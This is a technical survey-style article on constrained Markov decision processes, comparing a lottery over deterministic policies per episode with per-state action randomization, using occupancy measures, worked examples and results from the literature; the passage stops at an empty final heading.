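# Drawing one deterministic policy per episode versus randomizing actions at each state

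## Constrained decisions and the two places where chance can enter

Constrained Markov decision processes are models from operations research and reinforcement learning in which an agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some cost, on average, under a limit. The best behaviour in these models is often random, and the randomness can enter in two places. The agent can draw one deterministic policy at the start of an episode and follow it to the end, or it can randomize its action at each state. In the standard cases both methods can reach the same average reward and the same average cost, so the theory mostly leaves open which one to use.

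### States, actions and averages

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts in steps. At step $t$ the agent sees a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with a known probability $P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The starting state follows a distribution $\mu$. A run is one realized sequence of states and actions, and an episode is a run that ends.

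A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) sorts policies by the information they use. The most general policies can use the whole history of the run, a Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. All of these may choose actions at random, whereas a deterministic policy names exactly one action for each state. Unless time or history is mentioned explicitly, "deterministic" will also imply "stationary", so a model with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies.

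The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The formula gives the average total reward per run over a great many runs of the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. For episodes of a fixed length, one can drop the discount ($\gamma=1$) and sum over the steps, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) do in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*. The expected cost $V_c(\pi)$ has the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$.

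A constrained MDP puts the two together:

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le d.$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most $d$. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and some authors require a minimum amount of a second reward instead of a maximum cost. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a wireless network whose controller maximizes throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target.

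The limit $d$ applies to the expected cost, which is averaged over all the chance in the problem, including the starting state, the transitions and any random choices the agent makes. A single run can therefore cost more than $d$ while the policy still satisfies the constraint. Much of the difference between the two methods arises because the constraint applies to this average rather than to each run.

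One more quantity does most of the mathematical work. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, discounted if the model is:

$$x^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, describe the occupation measure as the expected total time that the process spends in a set of state-action pairs. Chen and colleagues multiply it by $1-\gamma$, which changes only the scale, so that the entries sum to one and each can be read as a weighted proportion of time.

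Expected reward and expected cost are both sums over this table of visits:

$$V_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad V_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x^{\pi}(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

If the agent takes some action in some state three times per episode on average and receives a reward of 2 each time, that state-action pair adds 6 to the expected total reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost, whatever the reward and cost functions are. These expectations don't depend on the order of the visits or on which visits tend to occur in the same episode.

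Which tables of visits can a policy produce? In the discounted model with finitely many states and actions, exactly the non-negative ones that satisfy a balance equation for every state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a}x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Visits to a state equal starts in that state plus discounted transitions into it. These equations, the objective and the limit are all linear in $x$, so the constrained problem is a linear program.

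### Why a constraint can make chance useful

A finite discounted MDP without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy, so randomizing cannot improve the result. Randomizing can help once there is a limit on cost, as a very small example shows.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps and only one state. At each step the agent chooses either "fast", which gives reward 1 and cost 1, or "slow", which gives neither. The expected cost of the episode may not exceed 5. There are two deterministic policies. "Always fast" earns a reward of 10 but has a cost of 10, twice the limit. "Always slow" stays within the limit but earns nothing. On a graph of reward against cost, these policies are the points (10, 10) and (0, 0), with no deterministic policy between them.

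If the agent follows "always fast" with probability $p$ and "always slow" otherwise, its expected cost and expected reward are both $10p$, so varying $p$ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the straight line between the two policies. The cost limit meets this line at (5, 5). No policy with an expected cost of at most 5 can earn a higher expected reward, because reward equals cost in every run of this example.

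Larger problems have the same geometry. Each deterministic policy gives a point, mixing two of them gives the segment between those points, and mixing many fills in a polygon. The cost limit cuts the polygon along a straight line, and the best remaining point is often on an edge, between two corners. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved a classic version of this result for long-run average reward with one limit on long-run average cost. If one particular state is reachable from everywhere under every deterministic policy, and some policy meets the limit, the optimum is either a deterministic policy or one that tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between two deterministic policies.

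An agent restricted to deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy, according to the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). The post gives an example with two states, left and right, and two rewards, a main reward and a second reward whose expected value must not fall below zero. Only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can move right, which earns $+1$ on the main reward and $-1$ on the second, or stay, which earns nothing. On the right, it can only stay, which earns $+1$ on both. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75. If it always moves when on the left, the second reward averages $-0.75+0.25=-0.5$, which breaks the constraint. The only permissible deterministic policy is therefore never to move, and its main reward averages 0.25. If the agent instead moves with probability 1/3, the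 second reward averages zero and the main reward averages 0.5, twice as much.

Replacing the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost gives an ordinary unconstrained MDP, but solving it does not reliably produce a policy that meets the limit, even when $\lambda$ is chosen well. The same post explains why. In the 10-step example, a fast step is now worth $1-\lambda$, so the agent always goes fast when $\lambda < 1$ and always goes slow when $\lambda > 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is indifferent, and the optimal mixture is only one of many solutions to the penalized problem. "Always fast" is another, although it breaks the limit.

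An agent that could count its steps would not need to randomize in the 10-step example, since a fixed schedule of five fast steps and five slow ones also gives reward 5 and cost 5. But some problems require randomness even when the agent has memory. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, describe a commuter who can cycle to work or try for a train that a strike often delays. The commuter wants a better than 90% chance of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey of less than 27. No deterministic strategy achieves both, even if it tracks how many times the commuter has tried for the train. The commuter can achieve both by choosing at random between two deterministic strategies, one that keeps trying for the train and one that tries twice and then cycles.

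Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, confirm that deterministic policies are not enough in general, but identify a class of problems where they are. If neither the starting distribution nor the transitions give positive probability to any single state, then some deterministic policy is optimal under the paper's technical conditions. Roughly, the fine detail of the state can replace the random draw. This requires a continuum of states, so the result does not apply to the finite models above.

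When randomization is necessary, the number of constraints limits how much is needed. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with $K$ constraints never has to randomize in more than $K$ states. This result applies to long-run averages in models where every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring set of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for discounted problems with $M$ constraints, where some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one would.

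There is also a computational reason to allow chance. With randomization, checking whether any policy meets the limits means checking whether a system of linear constraints on the occupancy measure has a solution. The blog post shows that the question is NP-hard when only deterministic policies are allowed, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. The proof takes a problem known to be hard, finding a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and encodes it as a constrained MDP.

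### One toss or ten

A policy lottery is a probability distribution over deterministic policies. Before the episode, the agent draws policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$, and it then follows that policy to the end. The policies with positive probability are the component policies, and the lottery's averages are weighted averages of theirs:

$$V_r=\sum_i w_i\,V_r(\pi_i),\qquad V_c=\sum_i w_i\,V_c(\pi_i).$$

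Per-state randomization uses a stationary policy that gives each state $s$ a probability distribution $\pi(a\mid s)$ over actions. The agent draws a new action from that distribution at every visit, so it may act differently on two visits to the same state within one episode.

The literature has no settled names for these. Main and Randour use the terms of game theory, in which a mixed strategy draws once at the start and a behavioural strategy draws at each step, possibly using the history. Li and colleagues distinguish an episodic mixture policy from a step mixture policy. Chen and colleagues use "mixing policy" for a draw at the start. Lu and colleagues use "mixture policy" for a random pick among policies that a learning algorithm has stored, which may themselves be random. Beutler and Ross's "mixed policy" can mislead readers who know game theory, because it randomizes at every step.

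In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) apply a lottery over policies to a medical agent built on a language model, which proposes diagnoses and requests tests. A separate controller decides when to accept the diagnosis, continue testing or defer the case for review. Each deterministic stopping policy accepts as soon as the estimated risk of error falls to a set threshold, and defers if that has not happened by a set stage. The controller was designed to minimize cost while keeping the error rate among accepted diagnoses to at most 20% and accepting at least 80% of cases. A single threshold and stage may not meet these targets at the lowest cost, so the controller draws one stopping policy for each patient episode and follows it throughout. A linear program sets the weights, and because it has two constraints besides the requirement that the weights sum to one, three component policies are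 always enough. The mathematics of the lottery is sound, but the practical gain is less certain, because a mixture with equal weights had a lower cost than the optimized one on the evaluation patients, although it had missed the targets during development.

In the 10-step example both methods take a line of arithmetic. The lottery draws "always fast" or "always slow" with probability 1/2 each, so

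$$V_r=V_c=\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot 0=5.$$

Per-state randomization flips a fair coin at every step and goes fast on heads. Each step then has an expected reward and an expected cost of 1/2, and

$$V_r=V_c=10\cdot\tfrac12=5.$$

Both methods also have the same occupancy measure, with five expected fast steps and five expected slow ones. A probability of one half works both for drawing the policy and for randomizing each action because there is only one state. With several states, the matching action probabilities must be calculated and can differ from state to state.

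Both methods therefore meet the limit exactly and earn the most that it allows, and their averages would stay equal even if the rewards or costs of "fast" and "slow" changed. They still differ in how they use chance, because the lottery decides a whole episode with one toss, while per-state randomization uses ten.

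## When the two methods give the same averages, and when they do not

The 10-step example has only one state, but usually the agent's choices affect which states it visits. Every lottery still has a per-state counterpart with the same averages, and vice versa, if the agent sees the full state and the expected number of visits is finite. But the counterpart uses different probabilities, and it may not exist if either condition fails.

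### From a lottery to per-state randomization

Suppose that a lottery draws policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$. Once the draw has fallen on $\pi_i$, the expected numbers of visits are the entries of $x^{\pi_i}$. Before the draw they are the weighted average

$$\bar x(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,x^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Each component's table satisfies the balance equations, so the average of these tables with weights $w_i$, $\bar x$, satisfies them too. This follows because the equations are linear and the weights sum to one, which leaves the starting term $\mu(s')$ unchanged.

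A division then gives a stationary policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar x(s,a)}{\sum_b \bar x(s,b)}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of visits to $s$ under the lottery, and the fraction is the share of those visits on which the agent takes action $a$. If the lottery never visits $s$, the denominator is zero and the policy can take any action there.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) that this policy has the same expected reward as the lottery. In apprenticeship learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without knowing the reward function. Existing algorithms returned a lottery over many learned policies, and Syed and colleagues wanted a single stationary policy, which is simpler to describe.

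The part that takes some proving is that the new policy really produces the table $\bar x$. Write $\bar n(s)=\sum_b \bar x(s,b)$ for the lottery's expected visits to $s$. By construction $\bar x(s,a)=\bar n(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, and putting this into the balance equations gives

$$\bar n(s')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_s \bar n(s)\,P_\pi(s'\mid s),\qquad P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

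Here $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the new policy. The expected visits that the new policy generates satisfy the same equation, so it is enough to show that the equation has only one solution. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two solutions. The starting terms cancel, which leaves $\delta(s')=\gamma\sum_s\delta(s)P_\pi(s'\mid s)$. The transition probabilities out of each state sum to one, so adding up absolute values over all states gives

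$$\sum_{s'}|\delta(s')|\le\gamma\sum_s|\delta(s)|.$$

With $\gamma<1$ this is possible only if $\delta$ is zero everywhere. The lottery therefore visits each state as often, on average, as the new policy does. Multiplying these visit frequencies by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the same average frequency for each action in each state, so the two have the same expected reward and cost.

The argument does not require $\bar x$ to come from a lottery. Any way of acting produces a table that satisfies the balance equations, so the formula also finds stationary equivalents for policies that use time or history. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this with an agent in a single state that loops a fixed number of times and then leaves. If it loops once, the table contains a discounted count of 1 for looping and $\gamma$ for leaving, since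 it leaves one step later. The equivalent stationary policy therefore loops with probability $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is 1/2 without discounting and 2/3 when $\gamma=0.5$. The conversion thus depends on the discount factor, and also on the starting distribution, which affects how often each component policy reaches each state.

In 2008, *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, already described the theorem for finite discounted models as well known, although Laroche and colleagues thought that nobody had formally proved it. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) has a version for continuous states that also covers lotteries over infinitely many policies.

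Discounting is not essential either. A discount factor $\gamma$ can represent a probability $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends after each step, so a discounted model is a special case of a model whose episodes end. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) proved that every finite occupancy measure comes from a stationary policy (the "cemetery" is the state in which an episode is over). For the measure to be finite, the policy that generated it must end the episode in finite expected time, but other policies in the same model may run forever.

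The conversion requires the occupancy measure of every component policy. If the transition probabilities are known, each measure can be found by solving a linear system with one equation per state. Otherwise, one has to estimate them from runs.

### Weighting by visits

Averaging the action probabilities directly, using the lottery's weights, fails whenever the component policies visit a state unequally often. The failure is most visible when only one of them visits the state.

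Suppose an episode starts at the door of a room. Under policy 1, the agent enters and presses a green button. Under policy 2, it walks away. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every state, so policy 2 also specifies one for the room, pressing a red button, although the agent never gets there. If the agent draws one of the two policies with equal probability at the start of each episode, it presses green in half of all episodes and never presses red. If it instead averages the two policies' action probabilities at each state, it enters with probability 1/2 and, once inside, presses each button with probability 1/2, so it presses red in a quarter of all episodes. If pressing red gives a reward of -100 and every other action gives 0, the expected reward per episode is 0 with the first method and -25 with the second.

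The conversion formula avoids this because it weights each component policy by its share of the visits. With $n_i(s)$ for the expected visits to $s$ under $\pi_i$, the formula becomes

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,n_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\,n_i(s)}.$$

In the room $n_2=0$, so policy 2 drops out and the agent always presses green.

The same thing happens less dramatically when all the component policies visit a state but some return to it more often. Take a single state with two actions and no discounting. Action A returns to the state with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the episode, and action B always ends it. An agent that always chooses A makes $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$ visits on average and so uses A twice. An agent that always chooses B makes one visit and uses B once. A 50/50 lottery between the two therefore has 1 expected use of A and 0.5 expected uses of B, and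 the formula gives

$$\pi(A)=\frac{1}{1+0.5}=\frac23.$$

An agent that chooses A with probability 2/3 returns with probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$ after each visit, so it makes $1/(1-\tfrac13)=1.5$ visits on average. It uses A on two thirds of these visits and B on one third. An agent that flips a fair coin at each visit returns with probability 1/4 and makes only 4/3 visits on average.

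| Method | Expected uses of A | Expected uses of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 lottery between "always A" and "always B" | 1 | 0.5 |
| A with probability 2/3 at each visit | 1 | 0.5 |
| A with probability 1/2 at each visit | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If A earned a reward of 1 and B earned nothing, the fair coin would earn a third less than the lottery. If B incurred the cost, the fair coin could exceed a cost limit that the lottery met exactly.

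### From per-state randomization back to a lottery

The tables that satisfy the balance equations form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that can have any number of dimensions. Its corners are exactly the tables of the deterministic policies, a standard fact that Denardo and colleagues build on. To see why a deterministic policy's table is a corner, suppose it were the average of two different tables in the polytope. Entries cannot be negative, so both tables would have zeros wherever the average does. Both would then belong to policies that choose the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, and by the uniqueness argument above they would be the same table, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

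Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. So for any policy, however it randomizes, some lottery over deterministic policies has the same occupancy measure.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relates the same two sets for long-run average costs, using the fact that an unconstrained MDP has an optimal deterministic policy. If some table lay outside the set of averages of deterministic tables, one could choose rewards for which its policy would outperform every deterministic one, contradicting that fact.

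To find the weights, one can remove the randomness one state at a time, which the literature calls splitting. Let $\sigma$ be a stationary policy that randomizes in state $y$, and let $\sigma^a$ be the policy that always takes action $a$ in $y$ and otherwise behaves like $\sigma$. The aim is to replace $\sigma$ with a lottery over the policies $\sigma^a$. The right weights are

$$w(a)=\frac{x^{\sigma}(y,a)}{n^{\sigma^a}(y)},$$

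the expected uses of $a$ in $y$ under $\sigma$, divided by the expected visits to $y$ when the agent always takes $a$ there. No other weights are possible if $\sigma$ ever visits $y$. Only $\sigma^a$ uses action $a$ in $y$, and it does so on every visit, so its weight times its visits has to equal the uses that $\sigma$ makes.

The conversion formula shows that the split works. Suppose each $\sigma^a$ gets a weight proportional to $\sigma(a\mid y)/n^{\sigma^a}(y)$, and we convert the resulting lottery into a stationary policy. In state $y$, the visit counts cancel and leave $\sigma(a\mid y)$. In every other state, all the components already act like $\sigma$. The conversion therefore returns $\sigma$, so the lottery has the same table as $\sigma$. In the example with actions A and B, the agent uses A once on average and would make two visits if it always chose A, so "always A" gets weight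 $1/2$. It uses B 0.5 times on average and would make one visit if it always chose B, so "always B" gets weight $0.5/1 = 1/2$. The split therefore recovers the original 50/50 lottery.

If $\sigma$ randomizes between two actions in each of 20 states, splitting the states one after another could produce $2^{20}$ component policies, over a million. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives an efficient algorithm that needs at most 21. In general, if $\sigma$ uses $m$ more actions in the states it visits than a deterministic policy would, $m+1$ deterministic policies are enough. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state.

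Denardo and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with any deterministic policy that uses only actions $\sigma$ also uses. It gives this policy the largest weight that $\sigma$'s table of expected uses allows, then subtracts the policy's weighted uses from the table. This leaves some action in some state with no expected uses, so the next round switches to another action in that state. Each round exhausts at least one action, so the procedure soon stops.

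For example, suppose an episode passes once through state 1 and then once through state 2. In each state the agent can go fast or slow, and it goes fast with probability 0.7 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. The policy "fast, fast" gets a weight of 0.4, the most it can have, because the agent goes fast in state 2 with probability only 0.4. The policy "fast, slow" gets a weight of 0.3, which covers the remaining probability of going fast in state 1. The policy "slow, slow" gets the remaining 0.3.

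Starting with "fast, slow" leads to a different lottery:

| Component policy (state 1, state 2) | Weight when starting with "fast, fast" | Weight when starting with "fast, slow" |
|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| fast, slow | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| slow, fast | 0 | 0.3 |
| slow, slow | 0.3 | 0 |

Both columns give fast a total weight of 0.7 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, so both lotteries have the same occupancy measure as $\sigma$. The weights are unique when there is only one state to split, but not when there are several, so an occupancy measure does not determine which lottery produced it. The choice of lottery can matter for single episodes. The agent goes fast twice in 40% of episodes with the weights in the first column, but in only 10% with those in the second.

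Sometimes fewer than $m+1$ policies are enough. Denardo and colleagues describe a model with two states in which the agent always stays where it starts and tosses a fair coin between two actions at every step. Here $m+1=3$, but two policies are enough. The lottery can draw "first action in both states" or "second action in both states" with probability 1/2 each. It can also draw, with the same probabilities, between the two policies that choose different actions in the two states.

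### How many policies an optimum needs

For discounted problems, the earlier bound of $K$ randomized states for $K$ constraints follows from counting equations. The linear program has one balance equation per state and one equation per cost limit, with a slack variable for the unused part of each limit. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with at most as many non-zero entries as equations. With $|S|$ states, all of them visited, this means at most $|S|+K$ non-zero entries. Each state uses at least one, because the agent must act there, which leaves at most $K$ for additional actions.

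Splitting this policy gives a lottery over at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. That is why three stopping policies were always enough for the two constraints in Wu and Rus's medical controller. When there is only one constraint the two solutions look very much alike. The per-state solution tosses a coin in a single state, and the lottery draws between two deterministic policies that differ only in that state. The coins can still have different biases. If the two policies choose actions $a$ and $b$ there, the odds are related by

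$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{w_a}{w_b}\cdot\frac{n_a}{n_b},$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the expected visits to that state under each policy.

A constraint that does not bind does not add to the count, because its slack variable takes up one of the non-zero entries. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a more precise count for a model with long-run averages. If the constraints that bind at the optimum span $r$ dimensions, $r+1$ deterministic policies are enough, so two binding constraints on effectively the same quantity count as one.

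Piunovskiy and Zhang proved that the bound of $K+1$ also holds in models with general state spaces where some policies never end the episode. They assume non-negative costs and some continuity. They also assume that any policy with infinite expected running time has an infinite total cost for the objective or one of the constraints, so such a policy cannot be a useful solution.

In December 2025 Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau removed the continuity assumptions and considered every policy instead of only the optimal ones. Their models have bounded rewards and episodes that end, and the expected time remaining after step $n$ must shrink to zero uniformly over all policies as $n$ grows. They proved that for any policy and any $d$ expected totals, such as a reward and several costs, some lottery over at most $d+1$ deterministic policies gives the same totals.

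This bound resembles the older one but is slightly weaker at an optimum, because $d$ includes the objective. With $K$ constraints, $d=K+1$, so the bound is $K+2$ policies. A policy that is not optimal sometimes requires the extra one. On a graph of reward against a single cost, a point inside a triangle can require all three corners, while an optimum lies on an edge and requires only two.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also give a formula for the smallest number of component policies that will reproduce a given set of totals. Each occupancy measure with those totals has a smallest face of the polytope that contains it, and the formula is the lowest dimension among these faces plus one. This is a valid upper bound, but it is not always the exact minimum. In the two-state example with fair coins, suppose the totals are the expected uses of all four state-action pairs, so that only one occupancy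 measure fits. That measure lies in the middle of a two-dimensional face, so the formula gives three policies. Yet two are enough, because the measure is also the midpoint between two opposite corners of the face.

### The absent-minded driver

All of this assumes the agent sees the state. The best-known case in which it does not is a puzzle about a driver with a poor memory. In the version given in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), a driver comes to junction X, where exiting has a payoff of 0 and continuing leads to junction Y. Exiting at Y has a payoff of 4, and continuing from there has a payoff of 1. The driver cannot tell the junctions apart and does not remember passing one already. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines this condition, absentmindedness, as being unable to recall whether one has been in the same situation before.

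A driver without memory has only two deterministic policies. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1, so no lottery over them can earn more than 1. Now let the driver toss a coin at each junction and continue with probability $p$. The expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) has the same figure, and *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) also finds that randomizing at each junction is strictly better than any draw made in advance. The coin does better because it sometimes makes the driver continue at X and exit at Y, which no memoryless deterministic policy can do.

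In another version, from *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the second exit has a payoff of 1 and every other outcome has a payoff of 0. Both deterministic policies then earn 0, and so does every lottery over them, while exiting with probability 1/2 at each junction earns 1/4 on average.

The lottery can also produce outcome probabilities that randomizing at each junction cannot. If the driver draws "always exit" or "always continue" with probability 1/2 each, he exits at X half the time, drives past both junctions half the time, and never exits at Y. If he instead continues with probability $p$ at each junction, the probabilities of exiting at X, exiting at Y and driving past both are $1-p$, $p(1-p)$ and $p^2$. The second is zero only if $p$ is 0 or 1, which makes one of the other outcomes certain. A driver who wants to avoid exiting at Y but accepts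 an even chance of the other two outcomes therefore has to toss the coin before setting out.

The conversion formula gives a wrong answer here. Under the 50/50 lottery, the driver continues once and exits 0.5 times on average, so the formula gives $p=2/3$. But a driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each junction continues $2/3+4/9=10/9$ times and exits 5/9 times on average. The proof fails because the driver treats X and Y as one state, although continuing leads to a different place from each. The next state therefore depends on more than the observed state and the action, so the problem as the driver sees it is not an MDP. If the driver could tell X from Y, the deterministic policy of continuing at X and exiting at Y would earn 4, and randomizing would not help. Kuhn's theorem, the game-theoretic result that the two ways of randomizing are equivalent, also assumes a player who remembers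 past observations and actions.

The same problem can arise in episodes of fixed length. Suppose an episode lasts two steps and starts in a state where the agent can stay or move away for good. A 50/50 lottery between "always stay" and "always move" gives 1 expected use of "stay" and 0.5 expected uses of "move", for a total of 1.5 expected visits to the state. An agent that stays with probability $p$ on each visit makes $1+p$ expected visits. To match the lottery's 1.5 visits, $p$ must be 1/2, but then the agent uses "stay" only 0.75 times on average. A policy that ignores the step number must use the same $p$ at both steps, even though staying leads back to the state after the first step and the episode ends after the second. The earlier 10-step example was unaffected only because the agent visited its single state ten times regardless of its actions.

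The remedy is to treat the step number as part of the state. The agent then tosses a fair coin at step 1 and, if it is still there at step 2, always stays. This works in general. According to the handbook chapter *Total Reward Criteria*, Derman and Strauch proved that, for a given starting state, every policy has an equivalent that randomizes using only the current state and the step number. The action probabilities come from the same division as before, carried out separately for each step:

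$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)}{\Pr(s_t=s)}.$$

The resulting policy has the same distribution of state and action at every step as the original policy, and therefore the same expected totals. So when the policy can use the step number, randomizing actions at each state can match a lottery over deterministic policies in this way, even if no stationary policy can.

### When the expected number of visits is infinite

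The other condition was that the expected number of visits is finite. An example from Laroche and colleagues has a single state, no discounting, and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the episode. An agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the policies "always leave" and "always loop". The expected number of departures is 1/2, and the expected number of loops is infinite.

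No stationary policy has these totals. If the agent leaves with any positive probability at each visit, it eventually leaves with probability 1, so the expected number of departures is 1. If it never leaves, the number is 0. Suppose leaving costs 1 and the limit on expected cost is 1/2. The lottery's expected cost is exactly 1/2, while the only stationary policy within the limit loops forever.

The equivalence holds again for any discount factor below 1. Under the formula, the agent then loops with probability $1/(2-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ it leaves with a probability of about 1% per step. It is still certain to leave eventually, but so late on average that discounting reduces the value of the departure to exactly 1/2. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average departure time grows without bound, and in the limit no policy can produce such a departure.

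*Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (Feinberg and Sonin, 1996) gives subtler examples. The original policy changes over time and is transient, which roughly means that it visits each state finitely often on average. Yet no stationary policy has the same occupancy measure from the given starting state. A finite total number of visits across all states would guarantee a stationary equivalent, so the total in these examples must be infinite. Step-dependent randomization still works because Derman and Strauch's result does not require a finite total. Long-run averages, where the run never ends, require separate conditions.

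### When neither method is necessary

Randomization is unnecessary in some atomless models, where no single state ever has positive probability. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) proved that for every policy, optimal or not, and every finite list of bounded rewards and costs, some deterministic policy has the same expected totals. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's result on optimal deterministic policies in atomless models rests on this more general theorem.

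A one-step example shows how a deterministic policy can match a randomized policy's averages. The state is a number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and going fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of $u$. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go fast has an expected reward of 1/2 and an expected cost of 1/4. Going fast whenever $u$ is below 1/2 gives the same expected reward, but an expected cost of only 1/8. Going fast whenever $u$ is between 1/4 and 3/4 matches both averages.

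With more costs the set of fast states becomes more complicated, but a suitable one always exists. For a single step this follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which concerns the values that several atomless measures can take together. Over many steps the problem is harder, because each choice of actions also changes how often the agent visits the states. Feinberg and Piunovskiy earlier proved that a deterministic policy is enough if it may use the step number. They describe the proof for policies that depend only on the state as much more difficult. For the harder proof, they first show that a continuous path connects the occupancy measures of any two deterministic policies, and that every point on the path is also the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. With only one reward, its expected total therefore takes every value between the two policies' totals. They extend the result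 to several rewards and costs by induction.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, gave two new proofs of the theorem that cover more general state spaces. They also showed that when single states can have positive probability, a stationary policy never needs to randomize among more than $d+1$ actions in any state to match $d$ expected totals.

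Converting between a lottery and per-state randomization preserves the whole occupancy measure, but the deterministic substitute matches only the totals on the original list, so the match can fail if a cost changes. For example, if the cost of going fast in the one-step problem changes from $u$ to $u^2$, the coin has an expected cost of 1/6, or about 0.167, while going fast between 1/4 and 3/4 costs 13/96, or about 0.135. Another deterministic policy also matches the new cost, but it uses a different set of fast states.

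## Which runs each method can produce

Two methods with the same occupancy measure can produce very different runs, because the occupancy measure does not determine which actions occur together in a run. In the 10-step example, the lottery has two possible runs, ten fast steps or ten slow ones, each with probability 1/2. Flipping a fair coin at every step gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ equally likely runs, and on average only one episode in 512 is all fast or all slow.

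An agent that draws one stationary deterministic policy per episode takes the same action every time it visits a given state, so it can never produce a run with two different actions in the same state. Randomizing at each state often produces such runs. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin between two actions on each visit to a state has a 3/4 probability of having used both by the third visit.

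When no state can occur twice in a run, a lottery over stationary policies can exactly reproduce the probabilities of runs under per-state randomization, though it may need more component policies. In the earlier two-state example, per-state randomization makes the two choices independent, so the agent goes fast twice with probability $0.7\cdot 0.4=0.28$. Under the two three-policy lotteries, that probability is 0.4 and 0.1. A lottery over all four policies, with the products 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18 as weights, gives every run the same probability as per-state randomization.

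### Kuhn's theorem

If policies may use the history of the run, each method can produce every probability distribution over runs that the other can. This holds for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets an earlier observation or action. Harold Kuhn proved it for finite games in 1953, and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite games in 1964.

Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, call two policies outcome-equivalent if anything that can happen in a run, such as a cost above 7 or three slow steps in a row, has the same probability under both. This is stronger than having the same occupancy measure. But the equivalent policy may need memory even if the original had none.

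### From a lottery to choices at each step

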